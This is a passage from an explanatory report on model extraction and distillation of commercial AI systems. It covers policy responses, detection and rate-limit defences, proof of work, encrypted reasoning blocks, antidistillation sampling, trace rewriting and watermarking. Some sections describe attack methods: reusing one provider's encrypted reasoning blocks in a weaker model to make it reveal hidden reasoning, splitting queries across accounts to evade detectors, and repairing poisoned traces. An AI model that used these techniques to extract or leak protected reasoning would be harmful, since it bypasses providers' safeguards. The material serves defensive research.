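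Congress has considered stronger measures. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was introduced on 15 April. It would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. An expert interviewed by O'Brien of the Associated Press doubted that President Trump would want to antagonise China's leader, Xi Jinping, shortly before visiting him.

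The same concern has held back sanctions. In June, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported that the government had nearly put DeepSeek on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it, but had held off to avoid escalating tensions. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property. By mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). When Reuters asked about this on 17 November, the Commerce Department referred it to earlier statements, including Bessent's. No provider appears to have sued any of the accused companies either.

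Distillation itself isn't illegal, which puts providers in an awkward legal position. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. A customer who ignores these terms breaks a contract, but in the alleged campaigns the account holder was often a false identity or a reseller, and a company that buys saved transcripts may never have agreed to the terms. Copyright probably doesn't help much, since American law protects only works with a human author. Using stolen cards and API keys is a crime whatever the purpose, but the provider would have to prove who did it, and a Chinese company may be out of reach of an American court.

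American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no commitments. According to one of Reuters' sources, Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data.

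## Can a provider detect or block extraction?

A provider can make extraction slower and more expensive, but every known defence also burdens honest customers in some way. Tests based only on queries miss attackers who use ordinary data or many accounts, and under a common cryptographic assumption, no such test can protect every model. Rate limits and computing puzzles increase the time or computation needed to get each answer, and shorter answers give an attacker less to learn from. Since August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have made it much harder to recover their models' hidden reasoning, according to their own measurements.

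### Testing one client's queries

Early attacks on image classifiers took a few real pictures and made many altered versions of them. The alterations were of a fixed size, chosen to show how the model responds near each picture. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) used this regularity to detect the attacks, with a method also called PRADA.

1. For each new query, it measures the distance to a stored selection of the client's earlier queries that received the same label, and records the smallest. With images, this is the ordinary geometric distance between two lists of pixel values.
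2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it removes any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. It calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the remaining distances follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the number is below a chosen threshold, it raises an alarm.

An honest client's distances might be 3.9, 5.2, 4.6 and so on, spread around an average. An attacker who always changes a picture by the same amount produces a distance of 5.0 repeatedly, which lowers the statistic.

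On a model that recognised handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks within 130 queries, without any false alarms. A third attack, which sends random images for a long time before changing its strategy, took 5,560 queries to detect. Detection was harder on a model that recognised traffic signs. The threshold that avoided all false alarms missed one of four attacks, while a higher threshold caught it after 440 queries. But the higher threshold produced many false alarms on series of very similar pictures, such as those a car sends as it approaches a road sign.

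Attackers who know about the test can hide their queries among useless ones that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten extra queries for each useful one. Suitable queries were also hard to make, since simple methods such as adding random noise failed.

Splitting queries across several accounts is a much easier way to evade detection. PRADA examines each client separately and needs more than 100 distances between that client's queries to run its test. One of the attacks on the digit model used 1,600 queries, so 16 accounts sending 100 each would never have triggered the test.

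PRADA also misses attackers who send natural data. The Knockoff Nets attack, for example, uses ordinary photographs, and the distances between them are much like those between an honest customer's queries. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that PRADA relies on malicious accounts mixing queries from clearly different sources, such as real pictures and altered ones. An attacker who draws every query from one source doesn't produce this mixture, even if all the pictures are artificial.

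### Signals across accounts

Large campaigns against language models use thousands of accounts, so providers look for signs that supposedly unrelated accounts are connected, such as the shared payment methods, synchronised timing and repeated prompts described in Anthropic's February disclosure. Anthropic has also built classifiers that recognise prompts designed to draw out reasoning, and it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

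OpenAI's system screens individual requests at one level and looks for coordinated campaigns at another. According to OKDIARIO, when OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts. In 2026, OpenAI acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose markedly over the summer.

These figures show how much activity OpenAI found, not how much data the attackers lost. Because proxy services replace banned accounts, the amount an attacker collects before each ban matters more. Anthropic says it sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after an operation starts, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Two hours at the Alibaba campaign's peak rate would still yield about 250,000 exchanges.

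Account signals don't help detect extraction when developers buy saved conversations instead of sending queries, because the conversations can come from legitimate accounts (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). The provider sees ordinary use and may never learn of the sale.

### The limits of watching queries

A better statistical test won't stop extraction for every model. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Karchmer studied defences that try to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and prevents them from reconstructing the model.

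A defence with both properties would force attackers to send the same kinds of queries as honest clients. If nobody could efficiently learn the model from such queries, the model would be provably secure.

Karchmer's main result is that, for models that decision trees of polynomial size can compute, any efficient defence that meets a basic requirement to let honest clients through must also let some attackers through.

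The proof relies on an assumption called Learning Parity with Noise. Suppose someone with a secret string of bits repeatedly picks some positions at random, adds up the bits there, and announces the positions and whether the total is odd or even. With enough correct announcements, anyone can solve for the secret, much as an attacker solves for the weights of a logistic regression. But if a fixed share of the announcements is wrong, nobody knows an efficient way to recover a long secret. Karchmer needs a strong version of the assumption, in which even some algorithms much slower than those usually called efficient fail.

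If the assumption holds, an attacker can send queries that serve a purpose but look random to any efficient observer. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) had developed this idea for a learner who studies an unknown function through an untrusted intermediary. The intermediary sees every query and answer but shouldn't learn anything about the function or the learner's goal. In model extraction, the intermediary is the provider's detection system. Karchmer's attack doesn't depend on the details of that system, and the attacker can choose all the queries in advance.

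The theorem shows that a defence can't be sound for all such decision trees, but not that every commercial model is easy to extract covertly. Extraction is also harder to hide when honest clients don't send random-looking inputs. Karchmer extended the technique to some less uniform distributions, but only for functions that depend on very few of their inputs. Real photographs and prompts have much more structure than any of these distributions. Providers can also use payment details and network addresses, which the theorem doesn't cover.

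### Raising the price of an answer

The Frontier Model Forum points out that how much a student model learns depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the attacker can get. The simplest defense is a rate limit, which caps how many queries an account may send in a given period.

Choosing a daily request limit that affects attackers more than customers is difficult. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, the average account sent about 850 requests a day. A programmer whose tools call the model at every step could plausibly send as many. A limit of 100 a day would have forced Alibaba to use about 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500, but it would also have made such tools nearly useless.

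How well rate limits work therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes attackers had exploited most often. OpenAI strengthened its signup controls after the July campaign, according to The Tribune. Stricter checks mean more paperwork for genuine students and small companies, and they don't stop an attacker who uses a real customer's stolen credentials.

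A provider can also charge for blocked requests. Anthropic has billed customers for some of them since 24 September 2026 to make repeated extraction attempts expensive. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that legitimate customers also pay when the filter blocks them by mistake.

### Proof of work

A provider can make clients spend computing time instead of charging them money. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes making each client solve a puzzle before it receives an answer, with harder puzzles for clients whose queries look suspicious.

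The puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The server sends a piece of text, and the client must find an ending for it that makes the hash start with a given number of zeros. The only practical method is trial and error. Ten zeros take about 1,000 attempts on average and twenty take about a million, but the server can check a solution with one calculation.

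To set the difficulty, the provider estimates how much each answer reveals. It divides its training data into parts, trains a separate model on each (250 models in the digit experiment) and compares their predictions for the query. The answer reveals little about the data behind any one model if nearly all of them agree, and more if they disagree. The provider adds up these amounts for each client and compares the total with what an honest client would have accumulated after the same number of queries. The required computing time grows exponentially with the difference.

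Dziedzic and colleagues measured the following total times in seconds, without and with the puzzles. The honest customer and the attacker with unrelated pictures sent the same number of queries, between 9,000 and 24,000 depending on the task. The attacker with similar pictures sent 8,000.

| Client | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 74 → 84 | 833 → 859 | 148 → 182 |
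| Attacker with unrelated pictures | 74 → 21,283 | 833 → 33,413 | 148 → 23,921 |
| Attacker with similar pictures | 59 → 67 | 278 → 286 | 132 → 163 |

Honest customers waited 3% to 23% longer, well within the researchers' limit of double the usual time. Attackers with unrelated pictures needed about 40 to 290 times as long. But attackers whose pictures resembled the training data waited no longer than honest customers, and they made the best copies. On the small photographs, their copy was 91.7% accurate, compared with 64.0% for the attacker with unrelated pictures. They reached that accuracy partly by training on additional pictures that they never sent to the provider.

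Even the largest slowdown adds only about nine hours of computing, which would hardly stop a company that wants to copy a valuable model. An attacker could also divide the queries among many accounts so that each accumulates only a small excess. Because the difficulty grows exponentially with that excess, the total work should fall sharply. To prevent this, Dziedzic and colleagues suggested setting the work required for each query independently of the client's history, but they left testing it to future work.

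The experiments may also understate the burden on honest customers, because they assume that these customers' data resembles the training data. A hospital whose scanner produces unusual images might be mistaken for an attacker. The method would be even harder to use for a large language model, since the provider would have to train dozens of additional models to estimate what each answer reveals.

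### Returning less

Returning less information with each answer, such as rounded scores, is simpler than judging who is asking. The logistic regression with secret weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5 returned probabilities of 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. If the service rounds these to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the same calculation gives weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49. The copy is no longer exact, but it is good enough for most purposes.

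Rounding works better against neural network attacks that calculate slopes from tiny differences between answers. It also affects customers who need small probabilities. If a fraud detector gives two payments probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001, rounding to two decimals makes both zero, and the customer can't tell which one to check first.

A provider can withhold the scores and return only the label, but a copy can still learn a great deal from labels. Juuti and colleagues found that switching from probabilities to labels had almost no effect on how often the copy agreed with the original. It did make the copy less useful for reconnaissance, in which an attacker uses the copy to design inputs that fool the original.

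*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) theoretically analyzes one of the simplest models, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary (a straight line when there are two inputs). With d inputs, an attacker who sees only labels needs a number of queries roughly proportional to d × log(1/ε) to reduce the error to ε. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes only about 50% more queries.

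When a provider returns only labels, honest customers can't tell a confident answer from a guess. For example, a clinic that sends doubtful cases to a specialist can't identify those cases from the labels alone.

### Encrypted reasoning

When a language model reasons before answering, its provider can withhold the reasoning, which is more valuable than scores. But in a long conversation, the model may need its earlier reasoning to continue, and the provider doesn't want to show that reasoning to the customer or store it for every conversation.

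*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers store a model's reasoning in encrypted form. The provider sends the encrypted block with the answer, often with a summary. The customer's software returns the block with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model. Each block includes an authentication tag, a code that only someone with the provider's key can calculate. If a customer alters the block, the tag no longer matches and the provider rejects the block.

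The tag proves that the provider made the block, but not that the block belongs to the current conversation. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green on the blog Cryptography Engineering, reported that altered blocks always produced an error but that customers could reuse unaltered ones. Green didn't consider the consequences dramatic.

In August, Panfilov and colleagues reported a more serious version of the flaw. The blocks were valid in other sessions, in other users' accounts and, in most cases, with other models from the same provider. Each provider seemed to use a single key for all its blocks. This let customers edit a conversation or switch to a cheaper model without losing the earlier reasoning. But an attacker could also give the strongest model's blocks to a less protected model and get it to reveal the reasoning, without breaking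 the encryption.

Anthropic had already closed part of this gap for Fable 5, whose blocks no other Claude model could read. In tests by Panfilov and colleagues, every Gemini model accepted blocks from every other Gemini model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from earlier generations.

### Binding a block to its origin

A provider can fix this by tying each block to the account and conversation it came from. The authentication tag can cover information outside the block, such as the customer's organisation, the model and the preceding messages. When a block comes back, the provider recalculates the tag with the current details, and a block from another account or conversation fails the check. No provider had published its exact design by July 2026, so implementations may differ.

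By the time the researchers published, the providers had acknowledged their report and the same attacks no longer worked, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI added further protections in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November. These models' reasoning is tied to the conversation that produced it, and if a customer edits an earlier message, the system discards all the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning blocks.

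Anthropic introduced similar restrictions model by model. KultureGeek reports that only the organisation that sent the original request can use a reasoning block from Claude Sonnet 5.5. With Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain parts of the earlier conversation.

Binding prevents an attacker from moving reasoning elsewhere, but the attacker can still ask a model to reveal it. OpenAI therefore also trains its models to refuse such requests and uses classifiers to check inputs and outputs, including data that the models pass to other tools.

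### How well the repairs work

OpenAI tested the combined safeguards with automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses, using six attacking models. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

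If these rates held in real use, collecting the 1,000 traces that were enough to train s1 would take about 110,000 attempts against the new system, even by the easier route, compared with fewer than 2,000 against the old one. That many attempts would be more likely to attract attention.

However, OpenAI ran the test itself and chose the attackers, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated it. Both the model and the safeguards differed in the comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from binding. Tom's Hardware reports that in September, OpenAI still had to bring partner-hosted services up to the same level of protection.

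Anthropic said on 12 October that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. This figure covers actual attacks rather than simulated ones, but only those that Anthropic can recognise. It also doesn't show whether the attackers gave up or moved to another provider. Anthropic says it doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new techniques.

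Neither measurement covers reconstructed reasoning, which attackers can still produce from ordinary answers and summaries.

### What customers lose

When reasoning is hidden, customers can't check how the model reached its answer, and a summary may omit the step where it went wrong. They also can't see what private information the reasoning contains before they share it. Programmers often publish logs of their sessions with AI tools, including the encrypted blocks that contain the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from public repositories and found 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, and 367 pieces of personal information. Some of the personal information came from the model's stored memory of the user, not from anything the user had typed. In other cases, people had removed private information from the readable part of a log but couldn't remove it from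 the encrypted blocks.

Binding makes such a leak less dangerous because a stranger's account can no longer use the block. Customers also lose some flexibility, and several developers had to rewrite software that edited earlier parts of a conversation.

Some honest requests look like extraction attempts. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its classifiers. If that rate applies to individual requests, the classifiers could still block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate ones. The company also says it has given up significant revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

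## Can answers be changed so that a copy fails or can be traced?

A provider can alter its model's answers so that a student model trained on them learns less, but most of the protection measured in tests disappears when the attacker filters the answers or trains the student further. Hidden marks that pass from the answers into the student have held up better in tests, but they don't prevent copying. Finding a mark shows only that marked text got into the student's training data, not who collected it.

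### Turning the gradient

Early defences of this kind protect classifiers that return probabilities. When a student trains on those probabilities, each class pushes the student's parameters in its own direction, and the push counts in proportion to the class's probability:

training step = y₁s₁ + y₂s₂ + … + yₖsₖ

Here y₁ is the probability returned for the first class and s₁ is the push from that class alone. The provider looks for false probabilities that point the sum in a harmful direction but stay within a fixed distance of the true ones.

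Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed prediction poisoning in 2020. It alters the answers to maximize the angle between the training step the student would take on the true answers and the step it takes on the altered ones. Gradient redirection, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2022, picks a target direction and moves the student as far that way as the limit on changes to the answers allows. This is easier to solve because the movement in one direction is a weighted sum of the probabilities. The provider doesn't have the student's parameters, so it calculates the movement on a stand-in model.

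The true answer for the photograph is 0.876 for "cat", 0.118 for "fox" and 0.006 for "lorry". Suppose the three pushes move the student −1, 0.5 and 2 units in the harmful direction. The true answer then moves it by −0.805, so the student improves. If the provider may shift 0.3 of the probability, it should move that amount from "cat" to "lorry". The new answer (0.576, 0.118, 0.306) moves the student by +0.095, which is slightly harmful.

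"Cat" still comes first, so customers who need only the label are unaffected, but those who use the probabilities will think the animal is more likely to be a lorry than a fox. The attacker can easily avoid the problem by ignoring the probabilities and training on the label alone, which reduces the copy's fidelity only slightly.

### Choosing tokens that teach badly

A language model's customers usually see only text, so the provider has to change the words themselves. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the model is writing. Their method, often shortened to ADS, adds a term to the usual formula for picking the next token:

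probability of a token ∝ exp(log p(token)/τ + λ × Δ(token))

The first term is the teacher's ordinary score for the token, with temperature τ. Δ estimates how much training on the token would harm a student's performance, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The provider calculates Δ as follows.

1. It takes a small open model as a proxy for the unknown student and computes the gradient of the proxy's loss on a set of reasoning problems.
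2. It moves a copy of the proxy a tiny distance ε along that gradient, which makes the copy slightly worse at reasoning.
3. For each possible next token, it subtracts the proxy's log probability from the worse copy's and divides by ε. A positive result means that training on the token would push the proxy towards its worse version.

The comparison in step 3 takes two runs of the proxy and gives nearly the same numbers as training the proxy on each possible token in turn and measuring the damage. That direct method would need a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary.

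Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the temperature is 1, and λΔ is −0.5, 0.5 and 0. The new probabilities are 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10. The second token, which was already a plausible choice for the teacher, is now the most likely one.

Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student, so the defence had to work on a student it wasn't designed for. In one test, the teacher kept 70% accuracy while producing traces that left the student worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

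### Rewriting the trace

A provider can let the model finish and then have a second model rewrite its reasoning trace. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, found that a plain instruction to make the trace less useful for training works surprisingly well. To improve the instruction, they had a language model propose new versions and scored each one by how badly proxy student models did after training on the rewritten traces.

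The best instruction reduced student models' accuracy by up to 61.3% and left them below 20% on two standard tests, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Stronger students lost more accuracy. The teacher model's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH.

That rise came mostly from the size of the rewriting model rather than from the defence. The rewriter had about 120 billion parameters and the teacher had 7 billion, so the rewriter corrected many of the teacher's mistakes. A provider protecting its strongest model has no stronger one to do the rewriting, and it must also pay to run a second model on every trace.

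### Can the attacker tell?

An attacker who notices the alterations can discard or repair the affected traces. Alterations made by ADS are often easy to spot. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes ADS outputs in which a correct final answer follows reasoning full of meaningless tokens and mixed languages.

Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, argue that a provider should alter only the parts of a trace that matter most to a student model. They prove that if the provider adds random noise of variance σ² to the logits of k tokens, the expected statistical distance between the altered and the original text is at most kσ²/2, a limit that grows with every token the provider alters.

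TraceGuard deletes sentences that begin with words such as "Wait" or "Hmm", where the model often changes its plan. The final answer stays the same, so the teacher's accuracy on MATH remained at 66.9%. Deleting up to 50 sentences per trace reduced a student's accuracy from 20.9% to 15.8%. ADS reduced it to 16.2%, but also lowered the teacher's accuracy to 60.0%. ADS changed the vocabulary of the traces more, scoring 0.51 on a measure of distance from the original, compared with 0.15 for TraceGuard.

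An attacker can't calculate that measure without the original trace, but can measure how predictable the text is to another language model. This comparison is less favourable to TraceGuard, whose traces were less predictable than normal ones. ADS traces were more predictable on average, possibly because of their repeated words, but varied more. Hartman and colleagues didn't test a detector on a mixture of normal and altered traces, so it is still unclear how hard either method would be to detect.

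TraceGuard also makes the reasoning harder for customers to check, because it deletes sentences they would particularly want to see, those where the model expresses doubt or corrects a mistake. The teacher's accuracy doesn't reflect this drawback.

### Students that adapt

The tests described so far mostly assume that the attacker asks each question once and trains on every answer. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) instead model a game in which the teacher may alter its answers up to a limit, and the student may then choose which released answers to concentrate on. They show that the student's best response is to weight each answer by exp(ηv), where v is the answer's value for learning and η is how selective the student is. When η is 1, an answer with a value of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a value of 0.

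To estimate v, the attacker sets some problems aside and measures whether training on a trace would move the student in the direction that improves its results on them. A clear solution scores highly. One ADS trace that broke down into repeating the word "raiding" scored poorly.

The same theory suggests a defence called Product-of-Experts, which needs less computation. It multiplies a power of the teacher's probability for each token by a power of a weak model's probability. This suppresses tokens to which the teacher gives a much higher probability than the weak model does, which are the tokens most likely to contain something the student hasn't learned yet. Allouah and colleagues measured the following accuracies, in percent.

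| Test | Defence | Teacher | Student, all traces weighted equally | Student, adaptive | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1× |
| MATH | ADS | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, ADS lowered the student's score by 23 points when the student learned from all traces equally, but by only 5 when the student adapted. The teacher also lost about 5 points, so against the adaptive student, the provider harmed its own product about as much as the copy. Even this attacker was weak, since it sent no extra queries and rewrote nothing.

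Even simpler methods work against ADS. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) restored much of the student's accuracy by deleting repeated passages from the traces before training. They then asked again the questions that the teacher had answered wrongly. With twice as many queries as questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest settings of the defence tested. Where the interface let them choose how the answer began, starting every answer with "First" helped further, and with enough queries it almost cancelled the defence at every setting that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. Anthropic has removed this option from its newer models, while DeepSeek still offers it.

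Further training can also repair most of the damage to a copy. Javaheri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to students distilled from ADS traces. When ADS reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10% or 30%, the students were clearly worse after distillation, but reinforcement learning made them nearly as good as a student of the unaltered teacher. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, and it reduced the teacher's accuracy by 86%. The researchers think even a 10% loss would probably rule out commercial use. The students had only half a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large models.

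Rewritten traces have proved harder to repair. Ma and colleagues tried running theirs through an automatic paraphraser and, in another test, giving extra weight to the most informative steps. Both attempts made the student worse. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a method that corrupts the style of the reasoning, and reports that the effect survived a stronger paraphraser that also reorders sentences. But Ma and colleagues tested only students trained to imitate the traces, without the reinforcement learning that undid ADS.

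Most of this work also assumes that the provider shows the full reasoning trace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now hide it, so ADS or rewriting would mainly help a provider that wanted to show full traces again.

### Honest customers under suspicion

A provider could limit the damage by altering answers only for customers it suspects of distillation. Suppose that 1,000 of a million accounts belong to distillers, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 900 distillers and 999 honest customers, so more than half of the customers who receive altered answers would be honest.

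Blocking these customers would be less harmful in one respect, because a blocked customer knows it and can complain. An altered answer looks like a normal one. If the teacher's accuracy falls from 87% to 82%, the customer gets five more wrong answers per hundred questions and has no reason to suspect the provider. Telling the customer would remove the problem but also warn the attacker.

Attackers can cope with wrong answers better than many honest customers can. An attacker can choose questions with known solutions and discard the wrong answers, while a customer who needs the answer often can't check it. Libon and colleagues add that a customer who can check will ask again after a wrong answer, so it makes little sense to assume that an attacker wouldn't. When they gave the attacker only as many queries as an honest customer would need to get correct answers, the student recovered almost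 completely at the stronger settings.

According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code showed that Anthropic's interface silently added descriptions of non-existent tools to the model's instructions in some sessions, apparently to spoil those sessions as training data.

### Answers that carry a mark

A provider can change some answers so that it can later recognise a copy trained on them. DAWN, a method for classifiers, uses a secret key to select a small share of queries and returns a wrong label for each. The provider records these errors and checks whether a suspected copy repeats them. An independent model would make few of the same mistakes. The method needs little change to the service, but some customers get answers that the provider knows are wrong.

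A provider can also watermark its model by training it on unusual input-output pairs. A copy often fails to learn these pairs, because the model processes them separately from ordinary inputs and the attacker's queries don't activate that part of the model. Entangled watermarks address this by training the model to process marked and ordinary inputs with the same neurons, so an attacker who copies the ordinary behaviour tends to copy the watermark as well.

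For text, a common watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into favoured and other tokens, and slightly raises the logits of the favoured ones. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, a 2024 paper, showed that a model trained on such text acquires a weak preference for the same tokens. If half the vocabulary is favoured, 1,000 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 500 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 550 would be strong evidence of the watermark. If the trained model produces favoured tokens only 51% of the time, the tester needs about 25,000 tokens for equally strong evidence.

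### One test in detail

Ma and colleagues use a mark that needs far fewer queries. Their rewriting model hides a statement of the form "trigger = target" in 10% of the traces. A student model trained on these traces learns to produce the target when it sees the trigger, so the mark acts as a harmless backdoor.

The null hypothesis is that the suspected model never trained on marked answers. The provider sends the suspected model K questions containing the trigger and counts how often the target appears. If the count reaches a threshold, the provider rejects the hypothesis. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a model that never trained on marked answers reaches the threshold.

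Suppose an innocent model produces the target by chance once in 1,000 answers, and a copy does so in 15% of its answers. With 20 questions and a threshold of one match, the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, and the test catches 96% of copies. Raising the threshold to two matches reduces false alarms to about 1 in 5,000, but the test catches only 82% of copies.

Ma and colleagues ran each test 100 times on students with and without marked training data. The table gives the percentage of alarms with 5 and with 20 questions.

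| Mark | Copy: Llama, 8 billion | Copy: Llama, 3 billion | Copy: Qwen, 1.5 billion | Innocent models, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced synonyms | 94 / 100 | 95 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 80 / 100 |
| Favoured tokens | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 39 / 88 | 0 / 1 |
| Messages inserted directly | 77 / 100 | 27 / 52 | 84 / 100 | 0 / 2 |
| Trigger and target | 100 / 100 | 55 / 99 | 98 / 100 | 0 / 2 |

The synonym test catches every copy with 20 questions, but it also flags nearly every innocent model, so a positive result is almost no evidence of copying. The trigger test distinguishes copies from innocent models well, but its false-alarm rate may not be "essentially zero", because no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At a rate of 2%, a provider that tested 50 innocent models should expect to flag one of them, so it would want a much lower rate before making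 a public accusation.

### Removing the mark

Ma and colleagues tried to remove the mark by deleting the tokens around every equals sign, by paraphrasing the traces, and by using a method designed to scrub statistical watermarks. The mark remained detectable each time, and the students became worse at mathematics. Paraphrasing made the mark easier to detect, probably because it repeated the association in new words. The scrubbing method looks for small shifts in word frequencies, which this mark doesn't cause.

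These tests assume that the attacker doesn't know the trigger and copies only one model. The companies accused in 2026 allegedly collected answers from several providers, which would dilute each provider's marks. The tests also didn't cover an attacker who discards the visible reasoning and has another model write new traces, which might remove the statement altogether.

A positive result doesn't show who obtained the text from the provider either, because a developer could train on marked text from published or purchased conversations without querying the provider. To trace the text, the provider would have to give each account its own mark and record which mark belongs to which account. Even then, it could identify only the account that first received the text.

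### Evidence without a mark

Dataset inference is a way to trace a copy without changing the answers, so customers are unaffected. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on than about similar new ones, and a copy can inherit some of this difference. The owner compares the suspected model's confidence on the original's private training data with its confidence on new examples, and tests whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. But the test depends on the training data being private, and language models learn from much of the same public text, so an independent model could show the same gap.

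Panfilov and colleagues looked for a different kind of trace in two open Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. They had recovered hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 through the flaw in encrypted reasoning. They gave Kimi K3 the first 1% of Opus's reasoning on a question as the start of its own, and let it write the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. They measured how many words and short phrases this answer shared with the beginning of Opus's answer to the same question. For comparison, they did the same with another open model, Inkling.

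The scores below cover 30 difficult exam questions, half of them in science and mathematics. Each score averages the best matches from batches of 1 to 100 attempts.

| Model | Opening taken from | Subject | Overlap without the opening | Overlap with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
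| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.239 | 0.241 |

The overlap rose for Kimi K3 on 29 of the 30 questions, and a shift this large would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 times. To test whether Kimi K3 simply imitates any opening it receives, Panfilov and colleagues gave it openings from Inkling and compared its answers with Inkling's. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, the change was not significant.

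Two other measurements, which also cover GLM-5.2, support the same conclusion. Both models predicted passages of Opus's and GPT-5.6 Sol's text much better than Inkling or DeepSeek V4 Flash did. A short opening from Opus also shifted both models' reasoning style towards Opus's, while Inkling and DeepSeek V3.1 showed no comparable change.

The effect would not have shown up in an ordinary comparison of answers, because without the opening, Kimi K3's answers resembled Opus's less than Inkling's did. This is consistent with a model that has learned several styles and uses the one that fits its context, which training on several teachers might produce.

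This evidence doesn't prove that Moonshot distilled Opus, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge. The small probabilities rule out luck, but Kimi K3 may have learned Opus's style from published conversations, a purchased dataset or another model that had itself trained on Claude's answers. It may also share some training material with Opus that Inkling lacks. The researchers add that they had few questions, that the recovered traces may contain errors, and that they didn't control how the models ran.

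A stronger test would measure how often models behave like Kimi K3 across many that certainly never trained on Claude's text. Such models are hard to find now that so much of that text is public. Anthropic could at least repeat the experiment with exact traces and far more questions, but outsiders have had no access to new traces since the providers closed the flaw.

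## Which ways of combining updates withstand Byzantine participants?

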